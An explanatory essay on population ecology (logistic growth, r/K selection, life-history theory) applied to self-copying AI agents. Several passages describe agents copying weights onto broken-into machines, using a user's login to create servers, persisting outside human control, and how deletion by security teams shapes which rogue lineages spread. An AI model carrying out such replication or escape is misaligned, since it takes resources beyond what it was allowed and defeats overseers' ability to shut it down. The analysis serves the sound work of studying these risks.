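# r/K selection, density dependence and carrying capacity in populations of self-copying AI agents

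## Population growth, limits and what counts as an AI copy

Population ecology studies how the numbers of organisms rise and fall. Two quantities are central to most of it. The growth rate, r, is the rate per individual at which a population grows when nothing limits it. The carrying capacity, K, is the population size at which births and deaths balance under given resources. Ecologists once used the two letters to sort organisms into fast breeders and strong competitors in crowded conditions. That scheme, r/K selection, later gave way to other theories, but it is still worth asking what natural selection favors when a population runs into limits. The question applies to anything that copies itself with inherited differences. Some AI agents can now start copies of themselves, and computing power and money limit how many can run at once, so one can ask whether those limits would favor many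 copies that are cheap to run or a few capable ones.

### Growth with and without a limit

Take a population of N individuals in which each produces b offspring per day on average and dies at a rate of m per day. The whole population gains bN individuals a day and loses mN. Its rate of change, written dN/dt, is therefore

dN/dt = (b − m)N = rN

This is exponential growth. Starting from N₀ individuals, the population after t days is N₀e^(rt), where e is about 2.718. It doubles every 0.69/r days, however large it gets. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, suggests a doubling time of days for a small AI model that spreads across household devices. A doubling time of three days would mean an r of about 0.23 per day.

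No population grows exponentially for long. At r = 0.5 per day, ten individuals would become about 220,000 in twenty days and 33 million in thirty, but some resource would run short well before then.

The simplest way to put a limit into the equation is to suppose that every extra individual makes life slightly worse for all the others. Let the birth rate fall from b to b − uN and the death rate rise from m to m + vN, where u and v are small fixed numbers. Then

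dN/dt = N[(b − m) − (u + v)N]

Now write r for b − m, as before, and K for r/(u + v). The equation becomes

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

This is the logistic equation, which Pierre François Verhulst first published in 1838. When N is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When N reaches K, the term is zero and growth stops. Above K, the term is negative and the population shrinks. The table shows the growth of a population that starts with ten individuals and has r = 0.5 per day, first with no limit and then with K = 1,000.

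| Day | Population with no limit | Population with K = 1,000 | Growth per individual per day, with the limit | Individuals added per day, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.495 | 5 |
| 5 | 122 | 110 | 0.445 | 49 |
| 10 | 1,484 | 600 | 0.200 | 120 |
| 15 | 18,080 | 948 | 0.026 | 25 |
| 20 | 220,265 | 996 | 0.002 | 2 |

The two populations are still similar on day 5, so the first five days of counts are enough to estimate r quite well but give almost no information about K. Growth per individual falls from the start, but the number added each day rises until it peaks at 125, when the population reaches half of K.

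Density dependence is any change in birth or death rates caused by the number of individuals already present. In the logistic equation, u and v represent all of this effect. Many deaths do not depend on density. A frost might kill a tenth of the insects in a field whether there are a hundred or a million, while starvation gets worse as more insects share the food. Similarly, if a hosting company closes one in twenty rogue accounts each week, however many there are, it reduces the growth rate by a constant amount. If the rental price of processors rises because more copies are bidding for them, that is density dependence. A constant death rate cannot by itself hold a population steady. If u and v are both zero, the population either grows without end or dies out, unless b exactly equals m.

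Density dependence can also reverse at low numbers, where individuals may do better when there are more of them. The logistic equation leaves this out. For convenience, it also assumes that per-capita growth falls in a straight line as the population grows, which is often untrue of real populations. It is useful here because it is the simplest model that contains both r and K.

### Carrying capacity as a balance point

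People use "carrying capacity" (K) in two senses that are easy to confuse. Range managers in the 1920s meant the density of livestock that could graze a piece of land for a given period without damaging it, which makes K a property of the land. Eugene Odum's 1953 ecology textbook popularized the other sense, in which K is the equilibrium of the logistic equation.

In the derivation above, K can change even when the environment's resources do not, because K equals r/(u + v) and r depends on the animals' own birth and death rates. If b = 0.6, m = 0.1, u = 0.0003 and v = 0.0002, then K is 1,000, and at that size births and deaths balance at 0.3 per individual per day. If a new hazard kills another tenth of the population every day, regardless of crowding, the basic death rate m rises to 0.2, r drops to 0.4 and K falls to 800, with the same land and food supply. Steady fishing lowers K for a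 fish stock in this way. By the same arithmetic, a security team that deletes copies at a constant rate would lower the carrying capacity for AI agents without removing any processors.

K also depends on who is living in the place. A pasture supports different numbers of sheep and cattle. Synthetic fertilizer greatly raised the number of people the same farmland could feed. A lineage of AI agents is all the copies descended from one ancestor that share its inherited traits. A lineage whose members can run on weaker hardware than their rivals would have a higher K in the same world. K is therefore a property of a type of individual under a set of conditions, and selection can act on it because types living in the same place can have different values of K.

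### What natural selection needs

Natural selection takes place when individuals vary, they pass their differences on to their offspring, and those differences affect how many offspring they leave. Without heredity, traits that help in one generation are lost in the next. If the differences don't affect reproduction, the mix of types can still change, but only by chance.

Given all three, even a small advantage compounds. If two lineages start with ten copies each, one growing at r = 0.10 per day and the other at r = 0.05, and neither is close to a limit, then after sixty days the first has about 4,000 copies and the second about 200. The ratio between them grows as e^((r₁ − r₂)t), so it depends only on the difference in growth rates and on time. The ratio is harder to predict as the lineages approach a limit, because the type that grows faster in empty conditions may not do better in crowded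 ones.

Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI systems increasingly meet the conditions for selection. Lineages of models replicate when companies deploy them, or when developers train a new model on an older one's outputs, a practice called distillation. They vary through training, and they compete for computing power, capital and attention. Systems whose behavior leads to more replication become more common, whether or not replication is their goal.

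Of the three conditions, variation is the one that does not arise automatically in software. Living things make errors when they copy their genes, but a computer copies a file exactly. A thousand exact duplicates competing for the same machines can rise or fall in number without any selection among them. Differences have to come from another source, such as further training, rewritten instructions or memories of different experiences, and they have to be passed on. If an agent has improved its own instructions but each new copy starts from the original file, the improvement is lost when that agent stops running. Lo and Zhao write that design, not biology, determines how faithfully a policy passes from one AI generation to the next.

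### Two kinds of self-copying agent

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, open web pages, spend money, read the results and decide what to do next. It is self-copying if it can itself carry out the steps that start another instance running. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the test suite RepliBench at the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, divide self-copying into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the system that holds them, installing a copy on computing hardware and persisting there for a long time. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are fixed by training and determine how the model behaves. The first three abilities contribute to the birth rate, and persistence determines the death rate. An agent that could copy itself every hour but lost each copy within minutes would have a negative growth rate,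 r.

Some self-copying agents would run their own copy of the model. Zhou and Freeman describe an "AI worm" that copies its model weights to each machine it breaks into, or downloads them again from a public site, and then runs the model there. Such an agent doesn't need anyone to give it access to a model, but it does need machines with enough memory and speed to run the whole model. This requirement rules out much more hardware for a large model than for a small one.

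Others would copy only their instructions and memory and rent the model from a provider. A March 2026 essay, *Personality Self-Replicators*, describes this possibility using OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents. A few text files, around 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. In the essay's harmless example, a user called Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud service. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to create a virtual server, downloads the public OpenClaw code, copies over the files that hold its name and personality, and starts the new instance. Both agents then use the same model over the internet, and neither has accessed its weights.

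*Personality Self-Replicators* allows a generous 1 megabyte for an agent's text files, including its history and to-do lists, compared with 1 terabyte for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters. At a slow home upload speed of 10 megabits per second, the text would take about a second to upload and the weights a little over nine days. Longer uploads slow copying and so lower r, although an agent whose weights are already on a public site can skip uploading them.

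In exchange for this speed, an agent that rents its model depends on others. It needs an account and a way to fund it, perhaps through a free tier or a credit card its user left accessible, and over time it would probably have to earn money. The model provider can also refuse to serve it. According to the essay, the agent could then switch to another provider or to an open model, so refusal by one company would threaten its survival but not necessarily end it.

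The two kinds of agent also differ in what their copies inherit. An agent that carries its own weights passes on its instructions and its abilities, which take training to change, while one that rents a model passes on only text. *Personality Self-Replicators* treats edits to that text, and to some extent the accumulated history logs, as the mutations on which selection would act. Such agents can split, merge and change quite freely while still working, so the boundaries between lineages may be blurry. The rented model's capability limits what the text can achieve. When the provider replaces that model with a newer one, every agent that relies on it may behave differently, although no inherited file has changed.

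AI agents have already copied themselves in tests, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) and Zhou and Freeman both report. Sustaining a population outside human control would be a further step. Sourbut's overview, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (9 October 2026), lists breaking into systems and breaking out of containment as things AI agents have already done, but "full escape" as still hypothetical.

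### Counting copies

Population size, N, is harder to determine for AI agents than for sheep, partly because an agent's weights can be stored without being run. Duplicate weights that nobody is running produce nothing and consume almost nothing, much like seeds in a jar. It therefore makes sense to use "copy" to mean one running instance of an agent rather than the file of its weights.

Even running instances are awkward to count. A provider can load one set of weights onto a cluster of processors and use it to serve many conversations at once, each with its own instructions and history and able to run independently of the others. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026. If all of those agents used one model, the count could be one or roughly 10,000, depending on whether we count models or agents. Theount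 also depends on whether it includes a helper that an agent runs for thirty seconds, or an agent that sits idle for a day waiting for an email. And a copy of a very large model may use as much hardware as dozens of small ones, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much hardware they use.

Lo and Zhao avoid this problem by defining an individual as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model therefore counts as several individuals, and population size measures computing power instead of the number of models deployed. Farmers have long used similar units. In Australia, they measure a paddock's carrying capacity in "dry sheep equivalents". One unit is a 50-kilogram castrated Merino ram in stable condition, and a growing 200-kilogram calf can count as five and a half.

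Carrying capacity, K, depends on whether a population is measured in copies or in compute. Suppose the available hardware provides 1,000 units of compute and nothing else limits the population. A lineage whose copies need one unit each can reach 1,000 copies, while one whose copies need fifty units each can reach 20. The first lineage's K is fifty times the second's when measured in copies, but the two are equal when measured in compute. A report that one kind of agent has "a higher K" may therefore mean only that each copy needs less compute, so any comparison between lineages has to give the compute per copy along with the number of copies.

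Lo and Zhao's unit also has a drawback, because their model assumes that individuals of the same type act independently. That is reasonable for separate copies of the reference model, but less so for the fifty units inside one large copy, which make every decision together and all stop if someone switches the machine off. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that independence is only an approximation in that case, and in an appendix they work through the extreme case where a whole lineage acts as one.

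Their unit of time also differs from the one in the table above. A generation in their model is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from three months to a year, because they are mainly concerned with models that companies build, sell and replace. The agents in Zhou and Freeman's account would double in days. An r per generation can't be compared with an r per day until both are converted to the same unit of time.

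## The r/K scheme and what it claimed

In 1962 the ecologist Robert MacArthur asked how natural selection works in a population at its carrying capacity, K, where births only balance deaths. Geneticists who followed Ronald Fisher measured a type's fitness by how fast its numbers multiply, but at K, a high growth rate, r, in uncrowded conditions seems to matter little. Suppose a population has settled at its limit of 500, and a mutant appears that can still replace itself when there are 600 individuals. The mutant's numbers rise and push the total past 500. The older type's deaths then exceed its births, and it declines until only the mutant's descendants are left, at 600. A mutant with a still higher limit would displace them in turn. MacArthur concluded that in such populations K "replaces fitness (r) as the agent controlling the action of natural selection" (quoted by Bradshaw and Holzapfel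 in *Life-Historical Consequences of Density-Dependent Selection in the Pitcher-Plant Mosquito, Wyeomyia smithii*, 1989).

The same argument works in terms of food. If every individual eats about the same amount, 600 individuals leave less food uneaten than 500 do, so the mutant wins because it can get by on less. Bradshaw and Holzapfel report that MacArthur expected selection to keep lowering the amount of a scarce resource that a population needs to hold its numbers steady. The one exception was a competitor that could spoil the resource for its rivals.

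"Replaces" slightly overstates the change. Mallet (2012), in *The struggle for existence*, points out that Fisher's measure was a type's growth rate at its current density, which already allowed for crowding. MacArthur had read it as the fixed growth rate in empty conditions. Under Fisher's definition, MacArthur's result was a special case of Fisher's rule.

The names came five years later, in *The Theory of Island Biogeography*, which MacArthur wrote with the biologist E. O. Wilson. When a species first reaches an island, food is plentiful and the population grows. Later the island fills up and food runs short. MacArthur and Wilson called selection in the uncrowded conditions r-selection and selection in the crowded ones K-selection. Under r-selection, the types that gather the most food and raise the most young do best, even if they waste much of the food. K-selection favors types that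 can still replace themselves when food is at its lowest, and "there must be no waste". Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002) note in *r- and K-Selection Revisited* that the book's predictions about how organisms would evolve fill only one paragraph.

### Pianka's table

Most biology students learned the version by Eric Pianka, who had worked with MacArthur. Pianka drew up a table of contrasts for an elementary class at the University of Texas and published it in 1970. The table below gives its main entries and one row from a later version.

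| | r-selection | K-selection |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Variable or unpredictable | Fairly constant or predictable |
| Deaths | Often catastrophic, regardless of density | More selective, dependent on density |
| Population size | Variable, often well below K | Fairly constant, at or near K |
| Competition | Often lax | Usually keen |
| Development | Rapid | Slow |
| First reproduction | Early | Delayed |
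| Body size | Small | Large |
| Breeding | Once | Repeatedly |
| Life | Short | Long |
| Resources | High growth rate | Lower resource thresholds, greater competitive ability |
| Offspring (later version) | Many and small | Fewer and larger |

The scheme reflected a real pattern, in that small, short-lived organisms tend to multiply faster. Pianka's chapter *Population Growth and Regulation* lists maximum growth rates (r) of about 60 per day for the gut bacterium *E. coli*, 0.015 for the brown rat and 0.0003 for humans. Small size doesn't guarantee fast growth, however, since the periodical cicada, an insect with a generation time of 6,050 days, multiplies more slowly than the rat.

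The list also changed between versions. The 1970 table, as reproduced by Reznick and colleagues, includes "lower resource thresholds", the entry closest to MacArthur's original argument. Pianka's later table omits that entry and adds a row on offspring, although the contrast between high fecundity and heavy investment in each offspring was already part of Pianka's argument.

By this point the scheme combined three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that crowding changes which type selection favors. The second is that stable environments keep populations crowded. The third is that crowding favors several traits together, namely large size, slow development, long life and a few well-tended young.

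### Crowding changes which type wins

Suppose two types live in the same place. Type A has r = 1.0 per day and K = 500. Type B has r = 0.6 per day and K = 1,000. Every individual, of either type, adds equally to the crowding, so both types respond to the total number, N. Growth per individual per day is then

A: 1.0 × (1 − N/500)

B: 0.6 × (1 − N/1,000)

| Total number, N | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of B |
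|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 286 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | 0 |

The rates are equal when 1.0 − 0.002N = 0.6 − 0.0006N, which gives N = 0.4/0.0014, or about 286. A grows faster below that total, and B grows faster above it.

When a few B arrive in a place that A has filled alone, the total is about 500. At that total, A only just replaces itself, while B grows at 0.30 per day and at first doubles every 2.3 days. As the total rises above 500, A shrinks, and B ends up alone at 1,000. A can't invade B in the same way, because a few A among 1,000 B have a growth rate of −1.0 per day and lose about 63% of their number each day.

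If both types start with ten individuals in an empty place, A gets well ahead before it loses. On day 4 there are about 215 A and 83 B, and the total has just passed the crossover. A peaks at about 316 on day 6, and B overtakes it shortly before day 8, so someone who counted only during the first week would wrongly expect A to win. By day 15, A is back to ten and B has passed 900.

So this claim holds, at least for some pairs of types. Roughgarden (1971), in *Density‐Dependent Natural Selection*, found the same pattern with a fuller genetic model. Mild environments led to a high K but a lower r, and harsh seasonal environments led to a high r but a lower K.

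The reversal doesn't happen for every pair, though. It happens here because each added individual lowers A's growth rate by 0.002 but B's by only 0.0006. If each added individual lowered both rates by 0.001, A would have a K of 1,000 and B a K of 600, and A would outgrow B by 0.4 per day at every density. Mallet stresses this case, in which density doesn't affect selection. Crowding therefore favors types whose growth it slows less, rather than slow growers as such. MacArthur and Wilson assumed that crowding would generally slow fast growers more, but that doesn't follow from the logistic equation and, if true, is a fact about organisms.

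The example also assumes that one A and one B burden the rest of the population equally. For AI copies of very different sizes, that would be reasonable only if N counted units of compute instead of copies.

### Stability and crowding

The claim about stable environments is more about ecology than selection, and it seems intuitive. Bad weather kills animals whether or not they are short of food, and the survivors then have plenty. Pianka cites a cold spell on the Texas coast in January 1940, after which commercial fish catches at three places were down by 93 to 95%. A population that keeps suffering such losses might spend most of its time recovering. Without them, it should grow until competition stops it.

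How often catastrophes happen matters as much as how severe they are. Suppose a catastrophe kills nine-tenths of both types A and B every ten days. B still wins, because the population has time to become dense again. Living alone, B would recover from about 98 individuals to 978 between catastrophes. If the same catastrophe happens every five days, A wins. Since both growth rates fall linearly as numbers rise, the winner depends only on the average total population over the cycle, with B winning above 286 and A below. The winner changes when the interval is about 5.4 days. A very unstable environment can therefore still favor the type with the higher K, provided that the population recovers quickly enough.

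The faster-growing type, A, can also win in an environment that never changes. If predators kill both types at a constant rate of 0.5 per individual per day and there are no catastrophes, A alone would settle at 250 and B alone at about 167. When the two live together, A drives B out. Predators may have held real populations down in this way. According to a 1949 textbook that Mallet quotes, pumas and wolves had kept the deer of Arizona's Kaibab plateau well below the number the range could support. A security team that deleted AI copies at the same steady rate would likewise favor the lineage that copies itself faster, even if the supply of processors never varied.

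Crowding can still affect species whose numbers depend heavily on the weather. In 1948 two ecologists found that they could predict the numbers of a small plant-eating insect, *Thrips imaginis*, from its past numbers and recent weather, and they saw no sign that density mattered. A 1961 reanalysis of the same data found pronounced effects of density. In Pianka's table of 138 animal populations, all but four tended to grow more slowly when they were denser, including all 15 insect populations. These results make it hard to infer the strength of competition from climate alone, though they do not show that insects usually live at carrying capacity.

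### Where the package of traits came from

The r/K scheme includes the familiar contrast between many offspring that each take little energy and a few that each take a lot. Pianka argued roughly that in an empty environment even small, poorly provisioned young can thrive, so a parent does best to produce as many as possible, as soon as possible. In a full environment the young face stiff competition, so a parent does better to make them good competitors. Good competitors usually have to be larger, and larger offspring take more energy, so the parent can produce fewer of them.

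Each step of this argument is plausible for some animals, but none follows from the arithmetic of A and B, which doesn't include bodies, ages or eggs. In the logistic equation, births count only if the young join the population. A parent could add 0.7 young per day by producing one well-fed offspring a day, of which 70% survive their first few hours, or by scattering 700 eggs a day, of which one in a thousand survives. If both kinds of parent die at a rate of 0.1 per day and respond to crowding as B does, then both have r = 0.6 and K = 1,000, and both would outcompete A in crowded conditions. The growth rate doesn't determine lifespan either. B's rate of 0.6 fits an animal with 0.7 births and 0.1 deaths per day, which lives for ten days on average in empty conditions, and also one with 5.6 births and 5.0 deaths per day, which lives for less than five hours on average.

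In MacArthur and Wilson's paragraph, the words "small family" describe a food shortage so severe that no parent can feed a large family, though a reader could easily take them for a prediction about inherited family size. The types that win are those that still manage to replace themselves, which they might do by laying one big egg or a thousand tiny ones.

The r column of the table has a better foundation. In a growing population, r is approximately ln(R0)/T, where R0 is the expected number of offspring an individual produces in its lifetime and T is the generation time. An animal that leaves ten offspring at the age of ten days and then dies has an r of about 0.23 per day. If it bred at five days instead, its r would double to 0.46. To reach the same r while breeding at ten days, it would need a hundred offspring. Early breeding is a large advantage in a growing population, and a small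 body takes less time to build, so rapid development, early reproduction and small size do belong together.

Pianka filled the K column with the opposites of the r traits. Reznick and colleagues write that the K traits are hard to justify on their own and mostly serve as a contrast to the r column. When a population stops growing, breeding early becomes less of an advantage, but this alone doesn't favor breeding late. An animal that breeds at five days is still less likely to die before it breeds than one that waits until ten. Selection favors waiting only if it brings some other benefit, such as a bigger body that can produce more young.

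Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018), in *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, make the same complaint and trace part of the problem to the equation, which doesn't specify whether crowding lowers births or raises deaths. They argue that species living at their limits can be small or large, short-lived or long-lived, depending on what kills them. Even the fast traits in the r column can evolve in a stable population if death rates are high and crowding harms the young or lowers adult fertility. Experiments with fruit flies in the 1980s and early 1990s had already given similar evidence, since flies kept in crowds evolved into better competitors without acquiring the other traits in the K column.

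If AI agents ran short of compute, the argument about crowding implies that selection would favor lineages whose copies can keep themselves running on little of it. Those copies would not necessarily be few, large, long-running or especially capable. Selection might favor a small model that needs little compute over a large one, unless the large one's abilities brought in enough extra compute to make up the difference.

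### Trees and sea turtles

If crowding produced the package, its traits should occur together, but in many species they don't. An oak is huge, grows slowly, lives for centuries and reproduces year after year, which are all K traits. It also drops enormous numbers of acorns and gives them no care, which are r traits. Sea turtles also have K traits, since they are large, take many years to mature and can breed for decades, but they lay around a hundred eggs at a time and give them no care after burying them on a beach.

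Pianka describes a continuum rather than two pure kinds of species. Every organism on it makes some compromise, and a species is an "r-strategist" only by comparison with another. The continuum accommodates intermediate species such as rabbits, which fall between bacteria and whales, but it describes sea turtles less well. A species halfway along ought to have a medium-sized body, a middling lifespan and a moderate number of moderately provisioned young. A sea turtle is near the K end for size and lifespan and near the r end for offspring, so any single position on the line misdescribes it.

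One explanation is that crowding can affect young and adults differently. In *Contrasting patterns of density‐dependent selection at different life stages*, Wright, Solbu and Engen (2020) built a model in which adult reproduction and offspring survival evolve separately, each with its own response to density. When crowding was weak at both stages, the numbers of young and adults closely tracked each other, and selection pushed both stages in the same direction. This gave the familiar range from fast-living species like houseflies to slow ones like blue whales. When crowding was strong at one stage, the numbers of young and adults became partly independent, and one stage could evolve to be fast and the other slow.

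Wright and colleagues suggest that mature oaks compete hard for room in the canopy, while density has much less effect on how many acorns survive to germinate. The pattern may be reversed in mayflies. Crowding hardly matters to the adults, which live briefly and mate in swarms, but it probably matters to the young, which spend far longer growing underwater. If so, "crowded" is too coarse a description of a mayfly population unless it specifies the life stage.

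## Why life-history theory replaced the scheme

Oaks, mayflies and sea turtles are among many species that don't fit the r/K scheme. Wright and colleagues, citing work by Stephen Stearns and by Henry Wilbur and colleagues, write that the scheme failed to explain life histories in as many as half of species. A life history is the schedule by which an individual develops, reproduces and dies. Biologists eagerly used the scheme to explain these schedules in the 1970s, but Reznick and colleagues say that by the early 1980s a proposal to test it would have looked naive. The scheme lost favor partly because of the species that didn't fit, but also because critics objected to how people used it and had a better theory to replace it.

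### What the critics found

In 1974 Wilbur, Donald Tinkle and James Collins argued that predators and variable environments had to be considered as well as crowding, and that single-cause explanations "have obscured rather than elucidated the evolution of life histories". Suppose minnows are equally uncrowded in two ponds, but a fish in the first eats mainly adults and a fish in the second eats mainly young. In the first pond, adults are unlikely to survive the year, so a minnow does best to breed early and put all its energy into breeding. In the second, an adult has a good chance of surviving, so it may do better to grow first and spread its breeding over several seasons. The r/K scheme would class both populations as r-selected because neither is crowded.

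Much of the research that the scheme inspired had a more basic fault. It guessed at the environment from the life history, when the theory was supposed to explain the life history by the environment. Reznick and colleagues illustrate this with K. W. Derickson's 1976 study of two lizard species. One species matured earlier and laid more clutches each season, so Derickson classed it as r-selected and the other as K-selected. From those labels Derickson predicted that the r-selected lizard would have more food available, store more fat, use it up faster when food was scarce and extract less energy from what it ate. Most of the predictions were right, but nobody knew how much either population fluctuated, whether crowding limited it, or how the risk of death changed with age. Even the assumption about food had been checked only superficially.

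Stearns made a similar complaint about the wider literature in 1976 and 1977, and also found a flaw in the pairing of r with K. A biologist can calculate r for a lizard from its life-history traits, such as the age at which it first breeds and the number of eggs it lays. Those traits aren't enough to calculate K, which also depends on the local food supply and how much the lizards interfere with each other. Stearns concluded that r and K "cannot be reduced to units of common currency", a passage quoted in *A Note on K-Selection* (Green 1979). This is a serious problem for a scheme that treats life histories as compromises between r and K, because using the scheme requires working out how much K an animal gains by giving up a little r, which can't be done from the animal's traits alone.

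By then the terms had also acquired too many meanings. G. D. Parry reviewed the literature in 1981, listed several different contrasts that biologists had called r- and K-selection, and recommended a narrower use. One biologist might call a species K-selected because it lived at high density, and another because it had a few large young, whether or not anyone had measured its density. Two biologists could therefore classify the same animal in opposite ways while agreeing on the facts.

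Templeton and Johnston reported a more direct conflict in 1982. They found that traits usually associated with r-selection had become more common in a population of the fruit fly *Drosophila mercatorum* under K-selection. Crowding therefore doesn't always produce the traits in the K column, though one population can't show how often it fails to.

Stearns reviewed the subject again in 1992 and concluded that r/K selection had been "suggestive and influential but incorrect". Interest in the theory had already fallen. Stearns counted an average of 42 references a year to it in a biological literature index between 1977 and 1982, and 16 a year between 1984 and 1989.

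### The part worth keeping

Most of these criticisms concern the traits in Pianka's table, not the idea that crowding changes which type selection favors, as it did for types A and B. Ecologists call this effect density-dependent selection. Boyce (1984), in *Restitution of r- and K-Selection as a Model of Density-Dependent Natural Selection*, defended the old terms in this narrow sense, in which they refer only to how crowded a population is and imply nothing about body size, lifespan or the number of young.

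Reznick and colleagues find this defense convincing, and in 2002 they divided the theory in the same way. They conclude that MacArthur and Wilson were right that crowding causes selection. Their evidence includes the laboratory fruit flies and wild pitcher-plant mosquitoes. Mosquito populations that had lived at different densities differed in competitive ability but not in life history, which supports MacArthur and Wilson's idea but not Pianka's extension of it.

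Reznick and colleagues also thought that the backlash had gone too far. For a time, they write, the controversy overshadowed crowding, food supply and fluctuating environments, which the scheme had rightly drawn attention to. They also credit the scheme with getting biologists to collect data. A 1970 review of lizard life histories had a full set of measurements for only 37 species, while its 1988 successor had one for 122. They set Stearns's verdict beside a more favorable one from the geneticist Laurence Mueller, who compared r- and K-selection to the frictionless hockey pucks of physics, which nobody expects to find but which are useful to reason about.

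The r/K scheme had no method for deriving a particular set of traits from an environment, and Pianka had relied on intuition for that step. Biologists now calculate the traits using the theory that replaced the scheme, called demographic theory or life-history theory.

### Survival and births by age

The arithmetic starts with the chance that a newborn survives to each age x (l_x) and the average number of offspring that a survivor has at that age (m_x). In species with two sexes, biologists usually count only females and their daughters.

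Suppose half of all newborns reach age one, when each survivor has two offspring. A quarter of newborns reach age two, when each survivor has four, and none live longer.

| Age, x | Chance of reaching it, l_x | Offspring at that age, m_x | Expected offspring, l_x × m_x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to two, which is the lifetime reproduction, R0:

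R0 = Σ l_x m_x

The symbol Σ means a sum over all ages. R0 does not account for when the offspring arrive, but the growth rate, r, does, and it can be calculated from the same table.

If the population grows steadily at a rate r, the number of births each year grows at that rate too. Individuals who are now aged x were born x years ago, when there were only e^(−rx) births for every one today. Of each of those births, a fraction l_x is still alive, and each survivor now has m_x offspring. For every birth today, parents aged x therefore account for e^(−rx) l_x m_x of a birth. The contributions from parents of all ages have to add up to one:

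1 = Σ e^(−rx) l_x m_x

This is the Euler–Lotka equation. For the animal in the table, it becomes 1 = e^(−r) + e^(−2r), which gives an r of about 0.48 per year, or growth of 62% a year. If the animal had both of its expected offspring at age one, r would be 0.69 and the population would double every year.

In a growing population, the factor e^(−rx) discounts late births, because an offspring born later joins a larger population and makes up a smaller share of it. The discount can be steep. Green cites Richard Lewontin's rough estimate that, in fruit flies, a 10% cut in development time was worth as much as doubling the number of offspring. If the population is steady, r is zero and there is no discount. In a shrinking population, the factor is greater than one, so late births count for more than early ones. Selection therefore favors later breeding when a population is in decline, as David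 Mertz, who studied the California condor, found.

Both r and R0 summarize the same schedule. Either one shows whether a population is growing, since r is above zero exactly when R0 is above one, but they can rank two types differently.

Green proposed replacing the contrast between r- and K-selection with one between growing and stable populations, and illustrated it with birds that breed every year from the age of one. If each adult raises two daughters a year and 40% of adults die each year, the population is stable when 20% of the daughters survive to breed. Raising an extra 0.1 daughters per adult each year then adds two percentage points to annual growth, while lowering the adult death rate from 40% to 30% adds ten. If 40% of the daughters survived instead, the population would grow, and the extra daughters would add four points, while the lower adult death rate would still add ten.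 Births therefore matter more, relative to adult survival, when a population is growing. Green's example from a stable population is the red-footed booby, a seabird that lays small clutches and raises its young slowly. Daniel Goodman, who studied it, had the impression that the birds put little effort into breeding.

Green concluded that selection favors a higher R0 in stable populations. That is true of these birds as long as crowding affects only the survival of their young, but not of stable populations in general. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996) complained in *When Does Evolution Optimize?* that the literature was full of statements that selection maximizes R0 or r, with little about when either is true.

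### Quick and Slow

A small example shows how much depends on those conditions. Two types live in the same place, and individuals of both types die after breeding. Each Quick individual leaves two offspring at age one, and each Slow individual leaves three at age two. Without crowding, every newborn survives to breed.

Slow has a higher R0 than Quick, 3 compared with 2. The Euler–Lotka equation for Quick is 2e^(−r) = 1, so r is 0.69 per year. For Slow it is 3e^(−2r) = 1, so r is 0.55 per year. Quick therefore grows faster in an empty place. After six years, one newborn Quick has 64 descendants in the latest generation, compared with 27 for one newborn Slow.

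Now suppose the place fills up and crowding kills only newborns, immediately after birth. Quick alone would settle at the density where half of its newborns survive, because each parent then replaces itself exactly. If a few Slow individuals arrive, half of their newborns survive too, so each leaves 1.5 surviving offspring and their numbers rise. This increases crowding until only a third of newborns survive. At that density Slow just replaces itself, while each Quick leaves two-thirds of a surviving offspring, so Quick shrinks by a third every year and Slow displaces it.

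Suppose instead that crowding adds the same death rate at every age. A population of Slow alone would settle where the added rate is 0.55 per year. About 58% of individuals then survive any one year, and a third survive two. Each Slow has three offspring if it survives the two years to breeding, so it leaves one on average. A Quick that arrives has two offspring if it survives just one year, so it leaves 2 × 0.58, or about 1.15, on average. Quick spreads and pushes the added death rate up to 0.69, at which half of all individuals survive one year and a quarter survive two. Quick then leaves one offspring on average and Slow only 0.75, so Quick replaces Slow.

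| | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime reproduction when uncrowded, R0 | 2 | 3 |
| Growth rate when uncrowded, r, per year | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Lowest newborn survival at which it can hold its numbers | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Highest added death rate, at all ages, at which it can hold its numbers | 0.69 | 0.55 |

In both cases the population is at its limit, with births and deaths in balance, so the difference in outcome depends on which individuals the crowding kills. Mylius and Diekmann (1995) showed the general point in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific about Density Dependence* by working out the best age at maturity for a hypothetical organism. They found that selection in a stable population may maximize lifetime reproduction, the growth rate or some other quantity, depending on how crowding acts. They concluded that anyone who studies the evolution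 of life histories "cannot escape the task of specifying how density dependence limits population growth".

Deaths at birth take the same fraction of every type's offspring, so they multiply R0 by the same number for Quick and Slow and leave their order by R0 unchanged. Crowding that reduced everyone's births by the same fraction would have the same effect. An equal death rate at all ages instead subtracts the same amount from every type's r, so it preserves the order of the growth rates. Slow does worse under this kind of crowding because it is exposed for two years before it breeds.

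The result in the newborn case holds only if the deaths come right at the start of life. If crowding killed the young at a steady rate until they bred, Slow's young would be at risk for twice as long as Quick's. Both types die as soon as they breed, so this would be the same as adding to the death rate at every age, and Quick would win.

In a stable population, selection favors the type with the highest R0 as measured without crowding, and crowding then brings the actual R0 down to one. Metz and colleagues point out that "selection maximizes R0" and "R0 equals one" therefore refer to different conditions. They recommend always writing r and R0 as functions of both the type and its environment, so that readers don't confuse the two.

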